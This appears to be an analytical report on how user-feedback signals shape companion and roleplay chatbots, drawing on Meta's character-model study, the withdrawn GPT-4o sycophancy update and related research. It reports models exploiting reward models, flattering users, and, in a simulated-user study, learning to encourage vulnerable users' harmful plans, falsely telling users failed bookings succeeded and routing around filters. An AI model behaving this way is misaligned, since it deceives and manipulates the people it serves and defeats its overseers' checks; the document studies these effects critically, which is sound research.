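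Some of the gains had little to do with how the characters wrote. Version 9 could draw a picture when a user asked for one, and a separate test of this feature showed a 1.7% increase in breadth, nearly all of that version's gain. Version 10 could also send pictures without being asked, which Meta calls the main cause of its 2.1% gain. The much larger jumps in depth with versions 11 and 13 are more likely to have come from training on preferences, although the paper does not break them down.

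Before the launch, however, annotators still chose OpenAI's GPT-4o more often than version 7, which they preferred in 46.2% of comparisons, up from 38.5% for version 2. In chats where testers tried to provoke mistakes, the share of replies that broke the creator's instructions for a character fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, according to a language model that judged the chats. Version 7 scored lower than the standard Llama model of the same size on a test of difficult math problems (50.5% compared with 68.0%) and on a programming test (66.6% compared with 86.0%).

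### Version 12 and the ceiling on win rates

The main reward model's scores on user traffic predicted that version 12 would be the best update of all, with its replies scoring higher than version 11's 70.7% of the time. But after launch, breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9%, the only clear decline in any of the post-launch tests. On internal traffic, version 12's replies scored higher only 43.7% of the time, so it was worse than version 11 by that measure.

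Meta's explanation is reward overfitting. A reward model is most reliable for replies like those annotators have compared. As reinforcement learning trains the chat model to earn higher scores, the chat model eventually produces replies unlike any in the comparisons, and the reward model may score these too highly. For example, if annotators liked the captain's moderate enthusiasm and no example showed too much of it, the reward model may have learned that more enthusiasm is always better. Further training would then make the captain more enthusiastic, which would raise the score but annoy the user.

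Results from before the launch suggest that the reward model overestimated improvements even when training went well. Annotators preferred each new version to the last 50.2 to 52.5% of the time, while the reward model scored the new version higher 53.6 to 57.6% of the time. A reward-model win rate of 70.7% was therefore more likely to come from the chat model exploiting weaknesses in the reward model than from a sudden, large improvement in its writing.

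Afterward, Meta decided that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%, and that a large gap between the user and internal figures should count as a warning. A team whose new model wins 70% of comparisons is supposed to suspect a problem and stop earlier, deliberately giving up some of the available reward.

The paper says that versions 13 to 15 respected the 65% ceiling on win rate, but its own results show version 14 at 68.1% on user traffic. That version also had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11, released before the rule, reached 66.5% and also succeeded. If Meta had applied the limit strictly, it would have avoided one bad update but also rejected two of its best.

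The internal win rate looks like a better guide. It was about 50% or lower for versions 8, 12 and 15, the three versions without a clear gain in breadth, and 57% or higher for the other five, which all had clear gains. Eight versions are too few to establish a rule, especially one found by looking back at the results. But the pattern makes sense, because a chat model that has learned to exploit quirks in one set of conversations may not do well on a different set.

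It is unclear what users disliked about version 12. Meta says emojis increased sharply in versions 11 and 12, which it corrected with new annotator instructions and a different mix of training data. However, the results table at the end of the paper shows emojis in only 16.7% of version 12's replies, compared with 27.8% of version 1's. The text and the table may refer to different sets of conversations.

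### Four biases in users' reactions

In a small study, predictions of whether users would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up mostly favored the same versions as the annotator-based reward model. But Meta decided not to use these predictions as direct rewards because it had found four ways they can mislead.

A thumbs-up usually comes too late to reward a clarifying question, because users give it to the concrete answer that follows. If the captain asks a user whether she wants comfort or driving tips, and she then gives his tips a thumbs-up, the question gets no credit. A model trained on these reactions learns to skip the question and write a long answer straight away.

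Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when both sides are exchanging thanks and compliments, so the reward model learns to score flattery and farewells highly. Han and colleagues trained Meta's general assistant directly on heart reactions. In their training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The word appeared in 0.72% of the original model's replies, 2.0% after moderate training on hearts and 2.8% after stronger training. Both trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their replies. In one case, a user said hello and the model answered that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day.

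Meta's paper links this bias to the April 2025 ChatGPT update that became known for flattering users. For that update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies with the type of conversation, and Meta gives romantic roleplay and image requests as examples. If, say, 90% of reactions are positive in one category and 60% in another, a model can predict reactions fairly well by recognizing the category, without learning what makes a reply good. This does little harm when the model ranks several replies to the same message, because the category affects all their scores equally. It is more dangerous in reinforcement learning, where the chat model could earn a higher score by steering an ordinary conversation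 into a category that users rate highly. The paper does not publish the actual ratios or report that such steering happened.

Someone who has enjoyed the last twenty messages is likely to react well to the next one even if it is dull. The models that predicted reactions therefore relied too heavily on the mood of the conversation so far, when Meta needed them to measure the quality of each reply.

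These problems explain the minor role Meta gave to users' reactions. When a predicted thumbs-up only helps to choose among a few finished replies, a bias in the prediction can favor the wrong reply, but the chat model cannot keep adjusting its writing to exploit that bias. Using continuation and thumbs-up together may also help, since a warm goodbye scores well on thumbs-up but badly on continuation. Some bias still reaches the chat model because it learns from the chosen replies.

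Annotators avoid some of these biases because they compare two replies at the same point in a conversation, and their instructions can be corrected. But they have to imagine what another person would find engaging. They do not know whether the woman who failed her driving test wanted a joke, and they will not meet the captain again.

### More cheerful replies and hidden emojis

The characters became more cheerful during the project. Meta reports that the share of replies with positive sentiment, as judged by a language model, rose from about 45% to 60%. In the detailed results, the share is 47.3% for version 1 and 63.0% for version 8, with no figures for later versions.

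Sentiment had already reached 55.6% in version 7, before the public launch, so more than half of the increase happened before Meta could collect thumbs-up or continuations from the public on a large scale. Annotators' preferences are a more likely cause than public feedback. Han and colleagues found a similar change in tone when they trained on hearts, so both kinds of feedback may favor cheerfulness. Neither result shows that people who chat with a cheerful character feel better.

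Replies averaged 52 tokens in version 1, rose to 68 in version 8 and fell to 45 by version 15. Lecturing became less common in the versions for which Meta published figures. Repetition was harder to reduce. "OMG" appeared in about 4% of replies, and "LOL" and "mind blown" in about 3% each. Meta wrote a program to remove overused phrases from the training data, which cut their use in live conversations by 60%.

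An experiment with emojis shows how hard it can be to find out why a model develops a habit. Meta suspected that the reward model gave higher scores to replies with emojis, so it removed all emojis from the text before scoring. Even so, the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

Meta concludes that the chat model was copying emojis from the earlier messages in its training conversations. This can become a loop across versions. If version 11 uses many emojis, they appear in the conversations Meta collects from it and uses to train version 12. Meta now cleans up such habits in the training conversations as well as in the reward model.

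Copying may not be the whole explanation, because the number of emojis more than doubled during training while the conversations stayed the same. The reward model's input still included the words. If it gave excited phrases higher scores, and the chat model had learned from ordinary text that emojis accompany such phrases, training would have increased both. Meta could have tested this by repeating the experiment with emojis removed from the conversations too. If the number had still risen, the cause would have to be the wording that the reward model scored highly.

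### What Meta did not report

The paper describes the product as promoting entertainment, social connection and well-being, but measures only how much people used it. Meta did not ask users whether they felt less lonely, slept less or saw their friends less often.

The seven-day tests also don't show long-term effects. A new feature such as pictures may attract people for a week because it is new. In Chai's thirty-day test, the target that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention, so gains measured over a week may not last a month.

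The results also leave out sexual content. Meta sorted conversations by purpose, including romantic roleplay, so it could have reported how often replies in each category became sexual and whether this changed between versions. It describes automatic filters, human review and safety testing before each release, and reports how often the models refused harmless requests, but not how often they went along with harmful ones. The refusal figures are unclear, because the rate falls below 5% on user traffic in the text but is 20.4% for version 15 in the table.

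What Meta considered harmful became a public issue in August 2025, five months after version 15, when Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) revealed an internal document of about 200 pages covering Meta's assistant and its chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* reported that the document called it acceptable "to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", although acceptable replies were not necessarily ideal. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine (Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors*) and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. In July 2026 it announced that it would alert parents if a teenager's AI chats suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if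 teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026)). The protections for teenagers listed in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), an August settlement, include a two-hour daily limit on Instagram and Facebook but do not mention AI characters. In October, Meta began letting parents see which topics their children raise in its assistant app, though not the conversations themselves (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026)).

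## Whether rerolls and ratings select for sexual and extreme content

Meta did not report how often its characters' replies became sexual, and the other companies that trained models on their users' reactions have not reported this either. Such training could still plausibly push a model toward sexual or extreme text, even if most users do not want it.

A model can give many different replies to the same message, some more explicit or intense than others. Some users prefer those replies. If these users also chat more than other people, they send more continuations, rerolls and ratings. The company trains on each of these signals, so a user who sends a thousand is counted a thousand times in training. The retrained model writes more explicit replies, and users' reactions to them become the data for the next round.

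A rise in sexual replies is not in itself a failure, because an adult who wants erotic fiction is well served by getting it. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, found that complaints about too little sexual content were far more common than complaints about too much. Selection for sexual content is a concern because some users never asked for it, and because minors should not get it even if they ask for it and rate it highly. A pooled count of rerolls and ratings does not separate these users from the adults who want it.

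### Selection with invented numbers

Suppose 10% of the candidate replies a chatbot writes are erotic, and the reward model always scores an erotic reply above a non-erotic one. With best-of-4 selection, the user sees an erotic reply whenever at least one of the four candidates is erotic, which happens 1 − 0.9^4 = 34% of the time. If the company then fine-tunes the chatbot on the replies it showed, about 34% of the new candidates will be erotic, and selection will raise the share that users see to 1 − 0.656^4 = 81%.

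The example depends heavily on the assumption that the reward model always ranks erotic replies first. A model that gave erotic replies no advantage or disadvantage would leave their share at 10%, and one that always ranked them last would cut it to 0.01%. Whether the share rises or falls depends on whose reactions the company counts.

Suppose next that 20% of users like erotic replies. These users accept 95% of erotic replies, meaning they continue without rerolling, and 75% of other replies. The remaining 80% of users accept 60% of erotic replies and 85% of others. The pooled acceptance rates depend on how many signals each group sends.

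| Signals per person in the minority, compared with other users | Erotic replies accepted | Other replies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 67% | 83% |
| Five times as many | 79% | 79% |
| Ten times as many | 85% | 78% |

Users have the same tastes in every row. In the last row, the one in five users who prefer erotic replies supply 71% of all signals, so the data favor those replies even though most users prefer others.

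How much this changes the chatbot depends on the training method. If the company only fine-tunes on accepted replies, the figures in the last row raise the erotic share from 10% to 0.1 × 0.85 / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.78) = 10.8%. After ten such rounds it would be about 21%. But a reward model that has learned the same small difference may rank erotic replies first nearly every time, which would again raise the share from 10% to 34% in a single round.

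The company could prevent this by giving each user the same total weight. Meta limits any one character to 3% of its training sample, and a similar limit per user would move the data back toward the first row.

### Who sends the most signals

Heavy users can account for far more than ten times as much of the data as everyone else combined. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) studied 573,453 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people had with a free version of ChatGPT and agreed to share. Users asked for some kind of fiction in 34% of the conversations, and 27% of those fiction conversations were sexually explicit.

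2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, so on average each of them had nearly 200 times as many as each of the other fiction users. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share of WildChat fell from 34% to 7.1%. A company that trained on every conversation would therefore give fiction almost five times as much weight as one that counted each person once.

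They did not recalculate the explicit share in the same way, so it is unclear whether the heaviest users were also the ones who wanted erotica. The most prolific user started almost the same fan-fiction scene, in which a character goes into labor, thousands of times. Training on pooled signals would pull a model toward tastes like this one too. WildChat may also have attracted people who wanted explicit text, because it required no account.

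There is less evidence from companion apps. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* includes 23 posts about compulsive sexual use of chatbots, so some people who want sexual content are heavy users. In *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of companion forums on Reddit, sexual roleplay was the main topic of fewer than 8% of posts about relationships with chatbots. Romance and companionship were each the main topic about six times as often. But some forums ban explicit posts, and people may not want to discuss their sexual chats with strangers. The study also gave each post only one topic, so a post mainly about companionship that mentioned sex did not count as sexual.

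There is therefore good evidence that a few people can dominate the data, but it is only plausible that in companion apps those people want more sexual content than other users do.

### What BlenderBot's users replied to

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether different engagement signals select for different kinds of reply. They used conversations with BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot from Meta. According to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), the chatbot's users were adults in the United States who had agreed that Meta could release their conversations for research. Users could give a thumbs up or down, but Pang and colleagues ignored those ratings and used only what people wrote next.

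They had 3.1 million of the chatbot's messages, and for each signal they trained a small model to predict whether a message would get the desired reaction. One signal was whether the user replied, which is Chai's continuation rule with *K* = 1. Others were whether the user's reply was long, and whether it was reasonably long and also positive or joyful in tone. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidates for each of its messages, and the system picked the one with the highest predicted score.

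Five crowdworkers compared each chosen reply with an ordinary BlenderBot reply and judged which was more sensible, engaging and friendly. GPT-3.5 labeled which replies were controversial or unfriendly, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time. The second column below is the percentage of comparisons the chosen replies won minus the percentage they lost.

| Signal used to choose the reply | Net wins | Controversial | Unfriendly |
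|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| At least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that people would answer made BlenderBot more controversial and less friendly, and crowdworkers liked the results no better than before. Pang and colleagues suggest that such replies may provoke people into responding. Choosing replies that would get a joyful answer halved the share of controversial replies, and crowdworkers preferred the results.

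The evidence that the joyful signal reduced controversial replies is stronger than the evidence that the "user replies" signal increased them. If each percentage comes from 200 replies, the joyful signal reduced the number from 34 to 17, while the "user replies" signal raised it from 34 to 49, an increase that could be partly chance. Unfriendly replies increased by only seven in 200.

The team also tried to predict whether users would send at least two, three, five or ten more messages, which is closer to Chai's version of the continuation rule. The predictions were right less than 60% of the time, when guessing would score 50%, so the team dropped the idea. Chai had far more data, but the result suggests that a single reply is little help in predicting the rest of a conversation.

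The BlenderBot study supports the claim that a continuation signal can favor provocative text, but controversial text is not necessarily sexual, and the team did not measure sexual content. The joyful signal might not reduce flirtation, because users who enjoy flirtation will often answer happily. The team also never retrained BlenderBot on the chosen replies or released the new version to collect more reactions, so the study does not test whether the effect grows with repeated training.

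### Simulated users and targeted replies

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested repeated training with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a version of Llama 3 that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, a second language model rated its replies as those users might, and the team trained the first model on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations.

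In one set of conversations, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rated the chatbot highly if it supported them. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging them. In another set, users asked for help with a booking that failed because of an error, and the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

The team then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. These users' background descriptions portrayed them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded harmful encouragement. The other users were independent and rewarded good advice. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them from these descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy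 and toxic language.

This result changes the argument about heavy users. In the invented example, the chatbot treated everyone alike, so the minority had to send more than five times as many signals per person to outweigh the majority. A model that can tell users apart can write erotic replies for people who reward them and other replies for everyone else, even if the first group is small and sends no extra signals.

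For adults this might be an improvement, since fewer people would receive unwanted sexual messages. But the model would not distinguish a teenager who responds eagerly to flirtation from any other user who enjoys it. A company that checked only the average conversation might also miss the change.

Unwanted advances suggest that companion apps have not distinguished between users this well. Replika's reviewers complained of advances very early in a conversation, when the model had little information about the user, and of advances that continued after they had objected. A small model may be unable to tell a lonely person who wants a friend from one who wants a romance, and so default to what pleases users overall.

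Williams and colleagues show what training can do if some users reward harmful replies, but they don't measure how many real users would. They used simulated users designed to reward the harmful behavior, and none of the conversations was erotic roleplay. Most conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and training became unstable when the team tried as many as ten.

A company can also tailor replies on purpose. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* describes a method in which a language model summarizes each user's preferences from past conversations, and the reward model uses that summary to score replies. One person's taste for erotica would then have less effect on what others see. But the summary could also help a model exploit a vulnerable user. The paper does not test the method on companion chats.

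### What chat logs show about escalation

If ratings have made companion apps more sexual, chatbots might turn real conversations sexual before users do. Chu, Gerard and colleagues' *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) used more than 30,000 conversations extracted from screenshots that people posted in 2022 and 2023 in Reddit forums about Replika, Character.AI, Chai and similar apps. The researchers ran every turn through OpenAI's moderation software and recorded when each side's sexual-content score first rose above 0.5.

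| Turn in the screenshot | User's first sexual message | Chatbot's first sexual message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 674 | 383 |
| 2 | 295 | 458 |
| 3 | 190 | 272 |
| 4 | 109 | 149 |
| Total | 1,268 | 1,262 |

Chu and colleagues conclude that users overwhelmingly start harmful exchanges. For sexual content, their counts support this only for the first turn. The chatbot's count is higher on each of the next three turns, and the totals are almost equal. Many of the chatbot's later messages were probably replies to an earlier message from the user. But a screenshot rarely starts at the first turn of a conversation, so it may leave out what led up to the exchange.

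The study gives better evidence of how the chatbot responds once a user turns sexual. It went along with it in roughly 60–70% of such cases and refused in fewer than 10%, although the program that classified these responses matched human readers' labels only 61% of the time. More sexual messages also tended to get more sexual replies.

These are also the conversations that people thought worth posting. The median one had five turns, too few to show a gradual change over an evening. Other forum members often found the harmful replies funny. If people also rate such replies highly as a joke, a reward model will learn to favor them.

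*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed complete logs instead of snippets. The logs contained 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. After a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to do so within its next three messages.

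Romance may have kept these people talking, or people who were going to talk for hours anyway may have been more likely to become romantic. Moore and colleagues cannot tell which. If romantic messages tend to come before long conversations, a reward model trained on whether users keep talking will score those messages highly, even if they do nothing to prolong the conversation.

The group is small and unusual, and most of the identifiable chats were with ChatGPT, not a companion app. The study coded romantic interest rather than sexual content. It shows a correlation that training on continuations could pick up, but it doesn't show that any company's training did.

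Complete roleplay logs from companion apps would be better evidence, but researchers rarely get them. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) began with 553 conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI. It excluded very short chats and roleplay unconnected to the user's real identity, which left 145. These exclusions made sense for a study of vulnerable users, but they removed the conversations that could show how a story becomes sexual. None of these studies tracks sexual content from start to finish across a large set of roleplay conversations, or compares successive versions of an app's model.

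### Other explanations and the cases they fit

Sexual text can appear in these apps for at least four reasons unrelated to training on users' reactions, and each would produce a different pattern.

| Explanation | When sexual text should appear |
|---|---|
| Explicit source text | From the first version, even without a request |
| Users steering the story | After the user or the character's creator introduces it |
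| Imitation of earlier turns | More and more within one conversation, after the first instance |
| Paid erotic features | Near subscription offers, and after the feature launches |
| Training on reactions | More in each new version, given the same openings |

AI Dungeon fits the first two, because within days of its launch it wrote sexual scenes that nobody had requested, and many players also asked for them. NovelAI fits them too, if it keeps its promise not to train on users' stories.

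Character.AI fits the second explanation best, because the people who write its characters often set up a romance in the greeting. The training text may also contribute. One user in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* guessed that the company had trained its characters on fan fiction about sex with doubtful consent. This would explain why some characters turned coercive without encouragement, but users cannot see the training data to check.

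Models imitate earlier messages in a conversation, which can make any of the other causes worse. Meta found that its model copied emojis from earlier messages even after the company had removed emojis from the text that the reward model scored. Sexual language can spread through a conversation in the same way. This helps explain the sudden escalation that some Reddit users describe in *Technically Love* (2026), but not a first advance in a conversation that had contained nothing sexual.

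Replika's paid features best explain its blurred pictures and much of the surge in complaints in late 2022. Some users whose reviews Namvarpour and colleagues studied thought instead that other people's bad behavior had corrupted the chatbot. Training on pooled votes could have that effect, but these users could not observe it happening.

Chai is the app most likely to have been affected by training on reactions, because it used continuations and rerolls on a large scale and changed its models often. Meta found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied with the type of conversation, which is a reason to expect such an effect but does not measure it.

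There is evidence that a few users can dominate the data, that rewarding replies that keep users chatting can favor provocative ones, and that repeated training can teach a model to exploit a minority of users. But nobody has shown that these effects together made a real companion app more sexual.

### What filters change

A filter can stop the compounding if it catches enough erotic replies. If the company in the first invented example removes 90% of the erotic candidates before selection and replaces them with new ones, users see an erotic reply 4.3% of the time instead of 34%. After the company fine-tunes the chatbot on those replies, the figure falls to 1.8% instead of rising to 81%.

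When erotic replies are rare, best-of-*N* selection multiplies their share by about *N*, and a filter that misses a fraction *f* of them multiplies that share by *f*. The share grows from round to round only if *N* × *f* is greater than 1. With four candidates, the filter has to catch at least 75% of erotic replies to keep the share from growing. With 16 candidates, the number Chai was using by 2025, it has to catch about 94%.

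This calculation assumes that the filter stays equally effective, even though training can teach a model to produce what the filter misses. Williams and colleagues saw something similar after using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. The therapy chatbot still learned to encourage harmful plans, although the only examples left were borderline cases that the filter had classified as harmless. Mixing in ordinary safety examples did not help much, even when they made up 75% of the data.

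*CharacterFlywheel* reports that Meta applies safety classifiers both to live conversations and to those it selects for training. Removing sexual conversations from the training data trains the model less toward erotic replies, but it also discards the rerolls and downvotes of people who objected, so the model learns less about when such replies are unwelcome.

A filter that checks only the text also treats an adult who asked for an erotic scene the same as someone who did not. To tell them apart, an app needs information from outside the conversation, such as a verified age and a setting the user has turned on.

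### How to isolate the effect of ratings

A company could measure the effect of ratings by training three copies of one chatbot on the same conversations, with no paid features involved. The first copy would use a reward model trained on users' real ratings. The second would use one trained on the same replies with the ratings shuffled among them, which would remove the information about what users liked. The third would use one trained on the real ratings, with every user given the same total weight.

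After each round of training, researchers would give all the copies the same harmless openings, then the same neutral user messages, and record how often and at which turn the model introduced sexual content. Any difference between the first two copies would be the effect of the ratings, and any difference between the first and third would come from heavy users. Testing whether the effect compounds would require new ratings of each copy's own replies, which the company should collect only from consenting adults. A separate set of openings, in which an adult asks for an erotic scene, would show whether a change that reduced unwanted sexual content also made the model worse at providing it on request.

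Outsiders could run a smaller version of this test with BlenderBot's public data. They could retrain the models that Pang's team used to pick replies, have BlenderBot again write 20 candidate replies to each message, and count how often each signal led to a sexual reply. Sexual replies may be rare in BlenderBot's general conversations. The conversations that Chai said it would release would be a closer match, because they come from a companion app and include labels for continuations and rerolls.

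## What engagement signals do to the writing

Choosing replies by users' reactions can also change how long replies are, how much they flatter the user and whether a story ever goes badly. Language models have some of these habits anyway, so finding one in a companion app doesn't by itself show that user ratings caused it. Researchers have measured a few of these effects. The evidence for others comes from company and user reports, or is only a plausible mechanism.

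### Reply length and returning users

In *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) looked for features of roleplay replies associated with higher retention. They used A/B tests run on a public roleplay platform between July and November 2023. They selected 53 pairs of models in which each model had at least 140 new users a day for a week and one had higher retention than the other on at least six of the seven days. They sampled 1,000 conversations per model, 106,000 in all, between 37,752 users and 8,115 characters.

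The researchers scored the models on nine features. Simple programs measured four, including the average number of words per reply, and GPT-4 judged the other five from samples of 100 short excerpts. For each feature, the researchers averaged the difference between the stronger and weaker models, then randomly swapped the scores within pairs 100,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

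Reply length had the strongest link with retention. Some of the stronger models averaged more than 100 words per reply, compared with 62 for all characters and 11 for users. Four other features were linked to higher retention: repetition, descriptions of actions and surroundings, expressing feelings or opinions, and staying true to the character's personality. Varied vocabulary, empathy, proactive replies and consistency with facts about the character showed no significant link.

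According to the abstract, how well a chatbot embodies its role has limited influence on retention. The results support this only for facts about the character, such as a birthday or family, because personality did matter. The test for facts was also weak, since only 14.2% of the excerpts mentioned any.

The correlation does not show that longer replies are better written, or even that length brings people back. The chatbots differed in base model and fine-tuning, and a more capable one may write longer replies and also tell better stories. Longer replies also have more room for description, which was itself correlated with retention, and Zhang and colleagues examined each feature separately. Engagement could also partly cause length, if people absorbed in a story write more and the model matches them. If length does bring people back, it may be because someone who types 11 words gets more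 story in return, even if the prose is mediocre.

A platform could test this by randomly assigning different length limits to users of the same model, then asking readers to compare passages of equal length. Other apps show no consistent pattern. Replika's founder blamed user feedback for replies that were too short, and Meta's characters ended up writing shorter replies than they had at the start. People may want longer replies from a narrator than from a character who acts as a friend.

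### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of users' votes contributing to flattery involves a general assistant, not a companion app. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday night the company was changing the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

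The new reward for users' votes was one of several changes in the update. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward.

Two training changes that are each harmless alone can together cause an enthusiastic reply to score higher than a frank one. In an invented example, a user asks whether she should quit her job tomorrow to sell candles. The main reward is 0.8 for a frank reply and 0.6 for an enthusiastic one, while the predicted user votes are 0.3 and 0.9. If training adds the votes with weight *w*, the totals are 0.8 + 0.3*w* and 0.6 + 0.9*w*, so the frank reply wins as long as *w* is below 1/3. It still wins at a weight of 0.2. If a second change favors pleasing replies just as much, the combined weight is 0.4 and the enthusiastic reply wins by 0.96 to 0.92.

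OpenAI's checks before the release missed the model's sycophancy, which none of the evaluations specifically tracked. The offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also among the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests, so the test was not an independent check on the training.

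In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. That may help with flattery that people soon tire of, but it would not help with a user who comes back for months because the chatbot always agrees.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the post does not compare the update with a version trained without the votes. The post is therefore a credible report that votes contributed, but it does not measure how much. Han and colleagues' test at Meta is better evidence of cause, because they varied the weight on heart reactions and the tone became more bubbly when they raised it. For companion apps, the evidence is Replika's admission that votes can teach a model to agree and the more positive tone of Meta's characters, though annotators probably influenced that tone more than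 users did.

In fiction, the same tendency could appear as a rival who quickly comes to admire the player or a guard who believes an unconvincing lie. The idea that users' ratings have made such scenes more common is conjecture.

### Questions, setbacks and endings

Rewarding continuation should favor questions, since questions lengthened threads on Reddit. Rewarding hearts, however, made Meta's assistant ask fewer questions. In the roleplay study, proactive replies, which included questions about what the user meant or liked, were not significantly linked to retention. A company could therefore train its characters to ask more questions and get longer conversations without more users returning.

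Too many questions can also spoil a scene. Latitude warns that characters written by Nova, one of AI Dungeon's larger models, can slip into "interview-style dialogue", asking one setup question after another without any real discussion. It advises players to ask for conversation about actual topics. Latitude trained Nova with techniques it had developed for Muse, which may include training on users' preferences, but it does not say what causes the problem.

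Engagement signals could also train a model to avoid letting the player lose. Suppose the cultists in the chapel kill the player's character. If she closes the app, Chai's continuation rule labels the death scene as bad, even if she found the ending fitting. If she rerolls until she survives, the reroll rule also labels it as bad. The continuation rule penalizes happy endings too, because nothing follows a story's last scene. Training on hearts can instead push a model to end things early, as when Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye too soon.

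Players have told Latitude "over and over" that modern models are too nice to let them fail or die. But this complaint is about language models in general. In its description of its first Wayfarer model, which Triangle104 reproduces in *Wayfarer-12B-Q8_0-GGUF*, Latitude attributes the niceness to alignment. A model trained to be a kind and harmless assistant may avoid killing the user's character even if no player has ever rerolled a death. It is well reported that models are too gentle, but the idea that engagement signals caused this is conjecture.

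Latitude's remedy was to change the training text. The first Wayfarer came out in January 2025, according to Featherless' *Wayfarer-12B* (2025). Latitude trained it on simulated games, each of which ran for 8,000 tokens or until the main character died. Fine-tuning on these games makes death more probable wherever the story has led up to it. Training on logs of real games might have the opposite effect, because players can undo a death before they continue. In August 2025 Latitude released Wayfarer 2, which has slower pacing and longer replies and can still kill the player's character. In its descriptions of the two models, Latitude does not say how often characters die or fail, so the evidence that the remedy worked is Latitude's own account and the models' popularity.

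### Clichés and training against them

Language models write clichés even without training from story apps. Training on ordinary text makes common phrases probable, and many roleplay models also learn from text by other models, which passes on phrases those models use often. In *Ozan v1 12B*, arbazsiddiqui reports that Mistral Nemo Instruct, a general 12-billion-parameter model, scored 9.47 on a test of overused AI phrasing. Fine-tuning on about 17,000 selected examples roughly halved the score.

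A developer who also makes models for Latitude got a similar result with Google's Gemma 4. *Gemma-4-31B-StyleTune* describes retraining only the output layer, which scores possible next tokens, on fiction cleaned of clichés. On 200 roleplay prompts, clichés fell from 1.23 to 0.52 per 100 words, or from nearly four to fewer than two in a 300-word reply. The description does not define a cliché. If the developer used the same list to clean the training text and score the results, the measured improvement may be larger than what a reader would notice.

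Neither starting model had been tuned on a story app's ratings, so those ratings cannot explain the original clichés. But both models had already been trained to act as assistants, and that training often uses people's preferences between replies. To tell which clichés come from ordinary text and which come from preference training, researchers would need to run the same tests on a model before and after preference training.

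Engagement signals could still make clichés worse. A user may enjoy a phrase the first time and be sick of it by the fiftieth, but a reward model that scores single replies will keep scoring it highly. A retention signal may not correct this either. In the roleplay study, models whose consecutive replies were very similar had higher retention. Most of the repetition was in descriptions of actions, while the dialogue changed, and the researchers think this kept the scene coherent. Length may explain part of the link, because two long passages from one scene are likely to share more material than two short ones.

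Latitude has used preference training against clichés. Before fine-tuning Muse, which it published in May 2025, it also rewrote the training stories to remove common AI phrases. Latitude says the first round of DPO gave Muse style from human-written books but made it somewhat less intelligent, and that the second round, on users' preferences, restored the intelligence and reduced the "wildness" of the first. By this account, the human books improved Muse's style more than users' preferences did, and those preferences mostly made the stories more coherent.

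Muse tends to write replies of more than 1,000 tokens, which Latitude blames on the first round of DPO. Here the extra length came from imitating books, not from users rewarding long replies.

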